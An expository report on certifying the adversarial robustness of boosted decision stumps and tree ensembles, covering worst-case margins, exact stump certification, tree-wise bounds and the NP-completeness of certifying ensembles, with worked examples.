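# Provably robust decision stumps and tree ensembles

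## Stumps, trees, boosting and the worst-case change to an input

A decision tree classifies an input by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold and following the matching branch down to an answer. Practitioners usually combine tens or hundreds of trees into an ensemble, and such ensembles remain a common choice for tabular data in health care and finance. An ensemble can be accurate on ordinary test data and still change its prediction when an input's features change slightly. Work on provable robustness tries to determine whether a small change could alter a prediction, and to prove that it could not when that is the case.

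Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, trained ordinary boosted trees to predict diabetes, with every measurement rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model got 22.7% of the test cases wrong. When each measurement could shift by up to 0.05, which is 10 units either way for a quantity recorded between 0 and 200, the worst shift for each case raised the error to 55.2%. About 42% of the correct predictions could therefore flip. Measurement errors of that size are not unusual, though they would have to fall in the wrong direction on the wrong features to have this effect.

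### Stumps, trees and sums of trees

The smallest possible tree is a decision stump, which has one split:

f(x) = w_l + w_r · 1[x_k ≥ b]

Here x is the list of features, x_k is the k-th of them, b is the threshold, and 1[·] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The stump returns w_l below the threshold and w_l + w_r at or above it. (Note that w_r is the size of the jump and not the value on the right.)

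A deeper tree chains such comparisons. Each one leads either to another comparison or to a leaf, which stores a number. The tree's output is f(x) = u_q(x), where q(x) is the leaf that x reaches and u_q(x) is the number stored there. Because each comparison involves a single feature, the inputs that reach a given leaf fill an axis-aligned box, called the leaf box, and the output is constant inside it.

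There are two common recipes for combining trees. A random forest trains its trees independently, each on a random resample of the data, and averages their outputs or votes. Boosting builds the trees one after another, each chosen to reduce the loss left by those before it, and adds them up:

F(x) = f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_T(x)

The prediction is +1 if F(x) is positive and −1 otherwise. A forest fits the same formula because an average is a sum divided by a constant, so a method that certifies sums of trees can also handle forests. Stumps are used with boosting because they are too crude on their own. Averaging does little to fix this because it mainly reduces variance. In the simulations in *Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000), boosting stumps worked well, while averaging stumps grown on resampled data worked very poorly.

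### The exponential loss as a reweighted fit

With labels y = +1 or −1, the margin of an input is yF(x), which is positive exactly when the ensemble classifies the input correctly. The exponential loss is exp(−yF(x)). It equals 1 when the margin is zero, shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows and rises very fast when the margin is negative. Now suppose that F is fixed and boosting adds a new tree f:

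exp(−y(F(x) + f(x))) = exp(−yF(x)) · exp(−yf(x))

The factor exp(−yF(x)) does not depend on the new tree, so it acts as a weight on the training point. In the next round, a point with margin 2 has weight 0.14 and a point with margin −2 has weight 7.4, about 55 times larger. Friedman and colleagues showed that AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, amounts to minimising this loss one tree at a time, although its inventors had described it as a weighted vote.

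Let W₊ and W₋ be the total weights of the positive and negative points on one side of a stump's threshold. Returning the value v on that side gives a loss of W₊·e^(−v) + W₋·e^v. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = ½ ln(W₊/W₋) and a loss of 2√(W₊W₋). With W₊ = 3 and W₋ = 1, for example, v is about 0.55 and the loss drops from 4 (at v = 0) to about 3.46. The algorithm adds the losses of the two sides for every candidate feature and threshold, then keeps the split with the lowest total loss.

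That calculation does not include the distance between the points and the threshold. A split that passes very close to a hundred training points scores the same as one that divides the same points down the middle of a wide gap. A large margin yF(x) is therefore weak evidence of robustness. For example, if a stump returns −10 below 0.500 and +10 from there upwards, a positive point at 0.501 has a margin of 10, but lowering the feature by 0.002 changes the margin to −10. Ordinary boosting works only on yF(x), which Andriushchenko and Hein call the functional margin. They call the distance to the decision boundary the geometric margin.

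### The worst case inside a box

The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x contains every input x + δ in which no feature changes by more than ε. This ball is a box because each feature can change independently, which suits models whose regions are also boxes. Each feature can also have its own ε. Adversarial changes in real applications are often more restricted than the ball allows. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a robustness test of models for peer-to-peer lending, allowed changes only to features that an applicant could plausibly alter, such as annual income and revolving credit balance. A proof for the whole box covers every smaller set of changes inside it, so a certificate that ignores such restrictions is still valid, though it may be pessimistic.

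The worst-case margin is the smallest margin anywhere in the ball:

G(x, y) = min over |δ_k| ≤ ε of yF(x + δ)

The input is robust if G(x, y) is positive. The robust test error is the share of test points that are not robust. It includes every point the model already misclassifies, because δ = 0 is an allowed change, so it is never lower than the ordinary test error, but it can be much higher. In Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments, boosted stumps that misclassified 2.9% of a breast-cancer test set had a robust test error of 98.5% at ε = 0.3, a large shift of nearly a third of each feature's range.

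Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, posed the problem as finding the distance to the nearest input that receives a different label. For a correctly classified point, the two formulations agree, since the point is robust at radius ε if that nearest input is farther away than ε. The distance version has the advantage of not requiring ε to be chosen in advance.

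According to Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, researchers have so far chosen ε arbitrarily for each dataset. They instead use the radius at which an ordinary random forest loses a tenth of its accuracy. They call a classifier robust at x if its prediction stays the same throughout the ball, whether or not that prediction is right. By this definition, a model that gave every input the same answer would get a perfect score. In this report, an input counts as robust only if the model also classifies it correctly.

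### Attacks bound the error from below, proofs from above

An attack searches the ball for an input that the model misclassifies. Finding one proves that the model is not robust at that test point. Such an input may still exist when the attack fails, so the share of test points that the model already misclassifies, or that an attack can make it misclassify, is only a lower bound on the robust test error. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports an attack with a success rate of 95.73% against a decision tree for credit-card approval. This shows that the tree is far from robust, but it doesn't show that the tree is robust in the remaining 4.27% of cases, where a different attack might succeed.

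A heuristic attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran such an attack and an exact optimiser on the same boosted trees. On a diabetes dataset, the attack needed an average change of 0.060 to flip a prediction, while the true minimum averaged 0.047. On the task of telling handwritten 2s from 6s, the attack needed 0.168, more than two and a half times the true minimum of 0.064.

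A proof works from the other side. It computes a number that provably does not exceed G(x, y), and if that number is positive the input is robust. Certified accuracy is the share of test points that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. Together the two approaches bracket the quantity of interest:

error under attack ≤ robust test error ≤ 100% − certified accuracy

The diabetes model from the beginning of this section has an exact robust test error of 55.2%. Andriushchenko and Hein also computed a bound that takes much less computation, by minimising each tree separately and adding up the minima, and got 61.7%. So 6.5% of the test points are robust but not certified by this bound. For ordinary boosted trees on the digits 2 and 6, the same bound was 100% and the exact value was 89.6%, so the bound certified none of the images, although about one in ten was robust.

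A certification procedure is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and complete if it certifies every input that is. The fast bound is sound but incomplete. Exact certification is both, and it produces a counterexample whenever the input is not robust. Kantchelian and colleagues gave the first such procedure for tree ensembles, using mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a general exact optimisation method whose running time can grow exponentially with problem size.

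### Training against the worst case

Training for robustness replaces the ordinary loss of each training point by the largest loss in the ball around it:

min over F of Σ_i max over |δ_k| ≤ ε of L(y_i F(x_i + δ))

The model is fixed first, and the worst change to each training point is then chosen for that model. Because the loss L falls as the margin rises, the inner maximum is L(G(x_i, y_i)), the loss at the worst-case margin. Computing the worst-case margin is therefore enough to compute the robust loss.

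When that computation is impractical, the robust loss can be approximated in two ways. Adversarial training runs an attack and trains on the inputs it finds, which minimises an underestimate of the robust loss. The other approach minimises a provable overestimate. Andriushchenko and Hein argue that the overestimate is the better target for trees because theirs is tight and quick to compute. Their argument depends on tightness, because training on a loose upper bound can make a model easier to certify but less accurate.

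Training a robust model and certifying a finished one are separate tasks. A certifier can process a model that nobody trained for robustness, as with the diabetes trees above, but the result is usually poor. Robust training alone gives no guarantee for a particular patient or applicant until someone runs a certifier on that input. Gerlach and colleagues found no correlation between the time a method takes to train a model and the time it takes to verify that model.

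### The older meaning of "robust boosting"

Much of the literature on "robust boosting" deals with wrong labels and outliers in the training data, not changes to the input. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) attributes the difficulty to the weights on training points. Under the exponential loss, a point with margin −5 has weight 148, so if its label is wrong, boosting keeps trying to fit an error it should ignore. LogitBoost reduces the problem by using the loss ln(1 + exp(−yF(x))), which keeps every weight below 1. But Long and Servedio proved in 2008 that random label noise can defeat any boosting algorithm built on a convex loss of this kind. Freund instead used a non-convex loss whose weights fall again for points with large negative margins, so the algorithm effectively ignores them.

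Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) showed in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the failure on Long and Servedio's data comes from the linear model class rather than from convexity. The same boosting scheme learns the best possible predictor at any noise level when applied to decision trees.

*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) also solves a min-max problem to minimise a worst-case error, but its worst case ranges over probability distributions close to the training sample. The method is meant to withstand label noise, and it assumes that nobody alters the inputs at test time. Robustness to label noise does not provide robustness to input changes, or vice versa. For example, a mislabelled point's worst-case margin under input changes is never larger than its ordinary margin, so a robust version of the exponential loss penalises that point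 at least as heavily as the ordinary version does.

### From evasion to guarantees

Until the mid-2010s, research on evading classifiers dealt almost entirely with models whose gradients an attacker could follow. Kantchelian and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper that attacked tree ensembles. They trained seven kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and, for 100 test images that all the models classified correctly, looked for the smallest change that would flip each prediction. The boosted trees (1,000 of them, of depth 4) had a test error of 0.25% and the random forest 0.20%. These two ensembles were the most brittle models under all four distance measures tried, more brittle even than linear classifiers with an error of 1.5%. The comparison with the linear classifiers is solid because the distances for both are exact minima. For the neural network and the kernel machine, the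 researchers had only attacks, which overestimate the distance, so the lead of those two models may be smaller than it appears.

The same paper tested a defence called adversarial boosting. Each boosting round added a copy of every training image with up to 28 of its 784 pixels changed to make the margin as small as possible. The hardened model was slightly more accurate than the original and seemed far harder to fool by changing a few pixels, but it was easier to fool under the ℓ∞ distance and two others. The exact solver had not finished on the hardened model after a day, so the distances reported for that model are the smallest found in an hour's search, and the true ones could be smaller but not larger. This makes the improvement against few-pixel changes less certain than the weakness under the other three distances.

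Chen and colleagues suggested that the repair failed because only the later trees learn from the altered images, while the fragile trees from the first rounds stay in the sum. Their method, published in 2019, accounts for the worst case when choosing every split, from the first tree onwards, but approximates it without a guarantee. Later that year, Andriushchenko and Hein provided a guarantee by computing the exact worst-case loss for boosted stumps and a provable upper bound on it for deeper trees.

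## Exact certification of a single tree and of a sum of stumps

The worst-case margin is a minimum over infinitely many inputs, but a tree ensemble returns only finitely many values. In principle, a certifier could therefore check every combination of leaves that some input in the ball reaches. For 100 stumps on 100 different features, there can be 2^100 such combinations, too many to list. Two kinds of model avoid this problem. For a single tree of any depth, a certifier only has to check the individual leaves that inputs in the ball can reach. For a sum of stumps, it can minimise over one feature at a time because each feature contributes to the sum separately.

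### The distance from an input to a leaf

A certifier finds the leaf boxes by walking down the tree. The root's box contains every input. A split on feature k at threshold b divides the box, with the left child keeping the inputs where x_k < b and the right child keeping those where x_k ≥ b. Each leaf's box has an interval from l_k up to (but not including) r_k for every feature k, and the interval is unbounded if no split on the path used that feature.

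The gap between an input x and a leaf box in feature k is

- l_k − x_k, if x_k lies below the interval,
- 0, if x_k lies inside it,
- x_k − r_k, if x_k lies above it.

In the ℓ∞ ball all features can move at once, each up to its own limit, so the distance to the box is the largest of these gaps and not their sum. The smallest change that alters the prediction is then the distance to the nearest leaf of another class:

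r* = min over leaves of another class of (max over k of gap_k)

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) sets out this calculation. For example, a tree might compare x_1 with 0.5 at the root, then compare x_2 with 0.6 on the left and with 0.2 on the right. The input (0.55, 0.45) ends in leaf D, which has class +1.

| Leaf | Box | Class | Gap in x_1 | Gap in x_2 | Distance |
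|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x_1 < 0.5, x_2 < 0.6 | +1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | x_1 < 0.5, x_2 ≥ 0.6 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | x_1 ≥ 0.5, x_2 < 0.2 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | x_1 ≥ 0.5, x_2 ≥ 0.2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nearest threshold is 0.05 away, but crossing it leads to leaf A, which has the same class. The nearest leaf with class −1 is B, so r* = 0.15. Reaching B requires changing both features, so a certifier that changed one feature at a time would miss B and report 0.25.

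Moving x_2 up by exactly 0.15 puts it on the threshold 0.6. This tree sends ties to the right, so the input is robust at every radius below 0.15 but not at 0.15 itself. Reaching leaf C would take slightly more than 0.25, because x_2 has to fall below 0.2. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) adds a tiny extra step to the distance wherever a strict inequality requires it. Its trees send ties to the left, so they need the step for upward moves. Chen and colleagues leave it out, so a successful change may have to exceed their r* by an arbitrarily small amount. The difference matters only when ε exactly equals a gap, which can happen when the data lie on a grid, as pixel values do.

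### Linear time

Computing every box and distance takes O(nd) steps for a tree with n nodes and d features. Calzavara and colleagues attach the boxes to the tree once, then measure distances for each new input.

Chen and colleagues also give a version that takes O(n) steps regardless of the number of features. It traverses the tree depth first and keeps track of the largest gap found so far on the current path. A split affects only one feature, so each node requires one comparison and perhaps one update. In the example, going left at the root raises the largest gap from 0 to 0.05. It stays at 0.05 at leaf A and rises to 0.15 at leaf B. A path can use the same feature more than once, so the traversal also keeps the current interval for each feature and restores it on the way back up. If an interval becomes empty, no input can reach that branch and the traversal skips it. A full tree of depth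 8 has 511 nodes. For images with 784 pixels, computing the boxes for all of these nodes would involve about 400,000 interval entries, while the traversal would make 511 node visits.

The traversal is even simpler when ε is fixed in advance. Andriushchenko and Hein let each feature range from x_k − ε to x_k + ε. At each node, they follow the left branch if some value in that range is below the threshold, and the right branch if some value is at or above it, so they may follow both. In the example with ε = 0.1, x_1 can range from 0.45 to 0.65, so both sides of the root are reachable. But x_2 can only range from 0.35 to 0.55, so the only reachable leaves are A on one side and D on the other. Both have class +1, so the input is certified.

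This version also works when the leaves store numbers instead of classes. The tree's exact worst-case margin is the smallest value of y·u_q among the reachable leaves. Computing it takes O(l) steps for a tree with l leaves.

### Why a sum of stumps separates

A sum of stumps has many trees, but no stump uses more than one feature. The stumps that split on feature k therefore add up to a function F_k of x_k alone, and the whole ensemble is

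F(x) = F_1(x_1) + F_2(x_2) + … + F_d(x_d)

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) calls such a function a meta-stump and uses it for a different kind of certificate, based on adding random noise to the input. With m different thresholds, F_k is a step function with m + 1 flat pieces. Its value on any piece is the sum of all left-hand values w_l plus the jumps w_r of the thresholds at or below that piece.

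Andriushchenko and Hein use this form to split the minimisation:

min over the ball of yF(x + δ) = Σ_k min over |δ_k| ≤ ε of yF_k(x_k + δ_k)

The left side cannot be smaller than the right, because no δ can make a term smaller than its own minimum. The two sides are equal because the worst δ_k for each feature can be combined into one vector δ that attains all the separate minima at once. This vector is an allowed change because every δ_k is at most ε in size, which is the ball's only condition.

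Suppose an ensemble uses 20 features, each with five thresholds within reach. Each F_k then has six reachable pieces, which gives 6^20 combinations, or nearly four quadrillion. Minimising feature by feature requires checking only 120 pieces.

### The algorithm, with an example

For each feature k that the ensemble uses, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute yF_k at the left end of the interval, x_k − ε.
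2. Collect the thresholds b with x_k − ε < b ≤ x_k + ε and sort them in ascending order.
3. Go through them in that order, add y·w_r at each one, and remember the lowest running total.

The lowest total is the minimum for that feature. The sum of the minima over all features is G(x, y), and the input is robust if this sum is positive. Stumps with the same feature and threshold must be merged before the scan because their jumps happen together, so a running total that included only one of them would not correspond to any actual input.

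As an example, take x = (0.5, 0.4) with label y = +1 and ε = 0.1, and three stumps:

| Stump | Feature | b | w_l | w_r | Value below b | Value from b upwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Without any change, the stumps return 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, so the margin is 1.9.

Feature 1 can range from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, stumps 1 and 2 add up to −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. Crossing 0.45 adds 1.2, bringing the total to 1.1, and crossing 0.55 subtracts 0.9, bringing it to 0.2, so the minimum is −0.1. Feature 2 can range from 0.3 to 0.5. Its total starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.8 at 0.35, so the minimum is 0.3.

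The exact worst-case margin is −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, which is positive, so x is certified. The input (0.44, 0.34), for example, has this margin.

Minimising each stump on its own gives a different answer. Stump 1 can fall to −0.5, stump 2 to −0.5 and stump 3 to 0.3, for a total of −0.7, which certifies nothing. But stump 1 reaches its minimum only when feature 1 is below 0.45, and stump 2 only when it is at least 0.55, so no input can reach both. Adding these two stumps before minimising excludes this impossible combination.

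Calzavara and colleagues describe the same effect in a vote of three trees. One feature has the value 11 and can move by up to 2. One tree gives the wrong answer if the value drops to 10 or below, and another if it rises above 12. Neither tree is robust, but they can't both be wrong at once, so the majority is always right.

Andriushchenko and Hein calculated the robust test error of ordinary boosted stumps on eight datasets, both exactly and by minimising stump by stump. The stump-by-stump method overstated the error by at most 2.1 percentage points, and on five of the datasets it gave the exact value. On some of those five, though, almost no input was robust, so the exact error was already close to 100% and could not be overstated by much.

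Certifying one input for an ensemble of T stumps takes O(T log T) time, most of it spent sorting the thresholds. The thresholds do not depend on the input, so someone certifying a whole test set could sort them once and then do only the scan for each input.

The method also covers more than two classes. A multi-class ensemble has one score F_c for each class c and predicts the class with the highest score. An input of class y is robust if F_y − F_c stays positive throughout the ball for every other class c. Each difference is a sum of stumps, with 2T terms if each class has T. For ten classes, the algorithm therefore runs nine times and takes the smallest result. This is still exact because the minimisations over classes and over changes to the input can be done in either order.

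### Finding the smallest change that flips the prediction

The three stumps above add up to at least 0.2 everywhere, so no change to the input can flip the prediction. Adding a fourth stump on feature 2, with b = 0.58, w_l = 0 and w_r = −1.0, makes a flip possible. The margin of x stays at 1.9, and a perturbation of at most ε = 0.1 cannot move x across the new threshold, so the certificate at that radius still holds.

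As ε grows, the worst-case margin changes only when the interval around some x_k takes in another threshold. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore test only the radii |b − x_k|, one for each stump, in ascending order, and stop when the worst-case margin is no longer positive. In the example, three of the four thresholds are 0.05 away from x and the new one is 0.18 away:

| Radius | Minimum for feature 1 | Minimum for feature 2 | Worst-case margin |
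|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| just above 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.18 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The smallest change that flips the prediction therefore has size 0.18. The algorithm also records which δ_k gave each minimum, so it returns a counterexample, such as (0.44, 0.58). Both features have to change, since raising feature 2 alone leaves a margin of 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9.

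The table needs two rows near 0.05 because of ties. Moving up by exactly 0.05 is enough to reach the threshold at 0.55, but moving down by exactly 0.05 is not enough to get below 0.45. For thresholds below x_k, the radius has to exceed the distance by the smallest step the computer can represent. (The formula in Andriushchenko and Hein's appendix subtracts this step in that case instead of adding it, which looks like a slip. Taken literally, it would miss the crossing and could overstate the smallest change.)

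In the worst case, the search runs the certification once for every stump, which takes O(T² log T) steps. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so the worst-case margin can never rise as ε grows, which makes a faster search possible. Chen and colleagues point out that a binary search can turn yes-or-no answers about robustness into a value for r*. A binary search over the sorted candidate radii would still give the exact answer, and for 300 stumps it would take about nine certifications instead of up to 301.

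### Measured running times

Andriushchenko and Hein timed their algorithm against a general-purpose MILP solver on their robustly trained stump ensembles. Both methods are exact, so the comparison is only about speed. The times are for the full test sets.

| Task | Stumps | Test inputs | MILP solver | Stump algorithm | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2 | 137 | 0.1 s | 0.2 ms | 529 |
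| Diabetes | 1 | 154 | 0.1 s | 0.3 ms | 393 |
| Non-coding RNA | 16 | 271,617 | 6.5 min | 69 ms | 5,655 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 274 | 2,027 | 37.7 s | 0.14 s | 267 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 83 | 1,990 | 14.5 s | 48 ms | 302 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 174 | 2,000 | 23.9 s | 91 ms | 260 |
| Traffic signs, 100 and roadworks | 109 | 1,380 | 8.1 s | 0.10 s | 80 |
| Traffic signs, 30 and 70 | 227 | 930 | 20.9 s | 0.47 s | 45 |

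The speed-ups range from 45 to 5,655 times but don't grow steadily with the number of stumps. The largest is on the dataset with by far the most test inputs, and the two smallest are on the traffic-sign data, which has 3,072 features per image. The diabetes and breast-cancer models have only one and two stumps, so their timings are weak evidence of how either method scales.

The MILP solver also handled all of these models, and 6.5 minutes is acceptable for evaluating one finished ensemble. The faster algorithm matters more when training on the exact worst-case loss, which requires these minima for every training point in every boosting round.

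### Splits that combine several features

Everything so far assumes that each split compares a single feature with a threshold. Some trees use slanted splits, which compare a weighted sum v_1x_1 + … + v_dx_d with a threshold. Andriushchenko and Hein mention that their approach can be generalised to such splits, but they work it out only for single features.

A single slanted split is easy to certify. Within the ball, the weighted sum can rise or fall from its current value by up to ε(|v_1| + … + |v_d|). A single tree with slanted splits is also manageable, but its leaves are regions with slanted sides, not boxes, so a certifier can't compute the distance to them one feature at a time. It has to solve a small linear program for each leaf.

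The argument fails for a sum of slanted stumps. Suppose one stump's output falls when x_1 + x_2 drops below a threshold, and another's falls when x_1 − x_2 drops below a threshold. Lowering x_1 moves both sums towards their thresholds, but lowering x_2 moves the first towards its threshold and the second away. With ordinary stumps, a certifier resolves such a conflict by adding up the stumps on the same feature. That doesn't work here because the effect of x_2 depends on x_1, so no function of x_2 alone can capture the conflict.

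### Trees that use more than one feature

The separation also requires each tree to use a single feature, but the trees can be deeper than one level. Explainable Boosting Machines, the subject of *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026), are sums of boosted trees of this kind. A deeper tree on one feature is still a step function, with more steps, so the same scan certifies these models exactly.

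The functions F_k don't have to be step functions either. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies sums of small neural networks, each taking one feature as input. The minimum of the sum is again the sum of the minima, but each minimum is harder to find because a neural network's curve has no list of thresholds to scan, and evaluating it at sample points can miss a narrow dip. The paper's algorithm brackets the minimum and repeatedly halves the bracket, each time using a neural-network verifier to check whether the curve stays above the midpoint.

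Bassan and colleagues use these minima to find the smallest set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees a prediction while all other features can move within the ball. They rank the features by how far each can lower the margin, then release them from the smallest drop upward for as long as the total drop stays below the margin. The method works equally well for stumps. In the four-stump example at radius 0.18, feature 1 can lower the margin by 1.2 and feature 2 by 1.0. The clean margin of 1.9 is larger than either drop but smaller than their sum of 2.2, so holding one feature fixed is enough. For general neural networks, the same problem can require exponentially many verifier calls.

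When a term depends on two features, minimising each term separately may not give the minimum of the sum. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features that take the values 0 and 1. One term depends on features 1 and 2, the other on features 2 and 3, and only feature 2 can change. The terms are −2 and 3 when feature 2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The sum is 1 in both cases, but minimising each term separately and adding the results gives −4.

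This resembles the conflict between stumps 1 and 2, but merging helps less here. Merging two stumps on the same feature gives a function of that feature, whereas merging these two terms gives a function of three features, and adding a term on features 3 and 4 would make it four. In an ensemble of deeper trees, such overlaps can link nearly all the features. If the trees fall into groups that share no features, a certifier can still treat each group separately, but it needs another way to find the minimum within each group.

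Refaeli and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of features becomes as hard as for general neural networks even when every term involves only a small, fixed number of features. Their theorem is about explanations, but Kantchelian and colleagues prove that certification itself is NP-complete for tree ensembles.

### Changes that depend on one another

The last premise is that each feature has its own interval of allowed changes, whatever the other features do. The worst changes to the individual features can be combined only if this holds. The intervals don't have to be equal or symmetric. A certifier can cut one off at the edge of the valid range, or shrink it to a point for a feature that cannot change, as in the credit-scoring test described earlier.

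Chen and colleagues note that their methods for trees also accept any axis-aligned box. They use this to measure how sensitive a prediction is to each pixel of a digit, by letting that pixel vary and holding the rest fixed. For many pixels, no value between 0 and 1 changes the prediction.

When the total change is limited, the certifier can no longer minimize over each feature separately. In the three-stump example, suppose the changes to the two features may add up to at most 0.1. Getting feature 1 below 0.45 takes slightly more than 0.05, and so does getting feature 2 below 0.35, so either change is possible but not both. The true worst-case margin is now −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7, while the sum of the separate minima is still 0.2. To find the true minimum, the certifier must choose which thresholds to cross within the limit, which is a knapsack problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On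 ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, used this connection to prove that exact certification of stumps is NP-complete for a family of such limits. A single tree doesn't have this difficulty. Wang and colleagues show that a certifier can still compute the distance to each leaf box in linear time, using the new measure of distance in place of the largest gap.

Features can also depend on one another because of what they represent. If a medical model uses height, weight and body-mass index, the separate minima may combine a lower weight with a higher index at the same height, which is impossible. A similar problem arises when a category such as occupation is stored as several columns, exactly one of which equals 1, since changing the occupation always changes two columns together. Horváth and colleagues avoid this by treating the category as one feature with a separate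 output for each possible value. The minimum for that feature is the lowest output among the values it can take.

In all these cases, the sum of the separate minima is still a valid lower bound as long as the intervals cover every change that can occur, though the bound may be pessimistic.

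## Why ensembles of deeper trees are hard to certify

A tree reaches a leaf at depth two only if two comparisons have specific outcomes, so the effect of changing one feature depends on the value of the other, even when each can change freely. A single deeper tree is still easy to certify by checking its leaves one at a time. An ensemble that sums several such trees is harder to certify because a change that lowers one tree's output can rule out the change that would lower another's.

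Take x = (0.5, 0.5) with label y = +1 and ε = 0.1, and two trees:

- Tree A returns −1 where both features are below 0.45, and +1.5 everywhere else.
- Tree B returns −1 where feature 1 is below 0.45 and feature 2 is at least 0.55, and +1.5 everywhere else.

Both trees return +1.5 at x, so the margin is 3. Each feature can range from 0.4 to 0.6. An attacker can make tree A return −1 by moving to (0.44, 0.44), or tree B by moving to (0.44, 0.56). No input makes both trees return −1, because feature 2 would have to be both below 0.45 and at least 0.55. The true worst-case margin is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so x is robust.

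The algorithm for stumps cannot find this minimum because it needs a separate function for each feature. Here feature 2 has no effect while feature 1 stays at 0.5, but does have one once feature 1 drops below 0.45.

### The tree-wise bound

The simplest response is to ignore the conflict. The tree-wise bound takes the lowest value of each tree in the ball and adds these minima up:

Σ_t (min over reachable leaves q of tree t of y·u_q) ≤ G(x, y)

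The inequality holds for the same reason as with stumps. Computing the left side takes one pass over the leaves of every tree, so the running time is linear in the size of the ensemble.

In the example, each tree can fall to −1, so the bound is −2. The true minimum is 0.5, so the input is robust, but a certifier that relies on the bound fails to certify it. The bound is exact when a single input reaches the lowest leaf of every tree, which is always possible if no two trees share a feature. But trees trained on the same data tend to split on the same informative features, so conflicts are common.

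This is the fast bound that overstated the robust test error of the diabetes trees. Andriushchenko and Hein also use it in training, since they can recompute it quickly enough in every boosting round.

### Finding a counterexample is NP-complete

A better algorithm can close the gap on many models, but probably no fast algorithm can close it on all of them. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes a tree ensemble's output positive. NP-complete problems are the hardest of the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would lead to one for all the others, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

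The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables with "or", such as

v_1 or (not v_2) or v_3

The question is whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. The translation works as follows:

1. Each variable v_i becomes a feature x_i, and x_i > 0.5 means that v_i is true.
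2. Each clause becomes a tree of depth three that tests its three variables one after another.
3. A clause is false in only one way. The clause above is false when v_1 is false, v_2 is true and v_3 is false. The leaf at the end of that path returns −m, where m is the number of clauses.
4. The tree's other three leaves return +1.

Suppose the formula has 13 clauses. If an assignment satisfies all of them, every tree returns +1 and the total is 13. If any clause is false, its tree returns −13 and the other twelve trees add at most 12, so the total is at most −1. The output is therefore positive for some input exactly when the formula has a solution. Building the trees takes linear time, so a fast method for finding such an input would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

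In the proof, the input ranges over the whole space, but the problem remains hard when the input is restricted to a small ball. Around x = (0.5, …, 0.5), a perturbation of any size ε > 0 can move each feature to either side of its threshold, so the ball contains a point for every assignment. The problem also remains hard for trees of depth two, because deciding whether at least g clauses of two variables can hold at once is also NP-complete. Each depth-two tree can return 1 if its clause holds and 0 if it doesn't, and subtracting g − ½ from the total makes the output positive exactly when at least g clauses hold.

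The NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it, but no known method gives a short proof of robustness for every robust ensemble. A certifier may have to rule out a very large number of leaf combinations.

### Trained models can be much easier than the worst case

The theorem shows that no polynomial-time algorithm certifies every ensemble unless P = NP, but it doesn't imply that any particular trained model is hard to certify. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the ensembles produced by boosting or random forests may be easy in practice. The trees in the proof are also unusual. Each has one leaf whose value outweighs all the other trees together, whereas boosting normally adds many small corrections.

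Restricting perturbations to the ball also removes much of the difficulty, because only the leaves that inputs in the ball can reach matter. If only ten trees in an ensemble of 100 have a threshold that a perturbation can cross, and each of those ten has two reachable leaves, there are at most 2^10 = 1,024 combinations to check. With a larger ε, perturbations can cross more thresholds, so the same model can be easy to certify at a small radius and very hard at a larger one.

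The number of trees alone is a poor guide to how long certification takes. Three groups of researchers applied the same MILP formulation to ensembles of 1,000 boosted trees that tell handwritten 2s from 6s:

| Model | Maximum depth | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Devos and colleagues | 4 | 0.66 s |
| Ordinary training, Chen and colleagues | 4 | 23.0 s |
| Robust training, Chen and colleagues | 6 | 91.5 s |
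| Adversarial boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues | 6 | unfinished after a day |

The groups used different computers and solver versions, which probably explains part of the spread. But Chen and colleagues ran both of their models in the same experiments, and the robustly trained one took four times as long. In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2021) could not explain why the solver did so well on their model.

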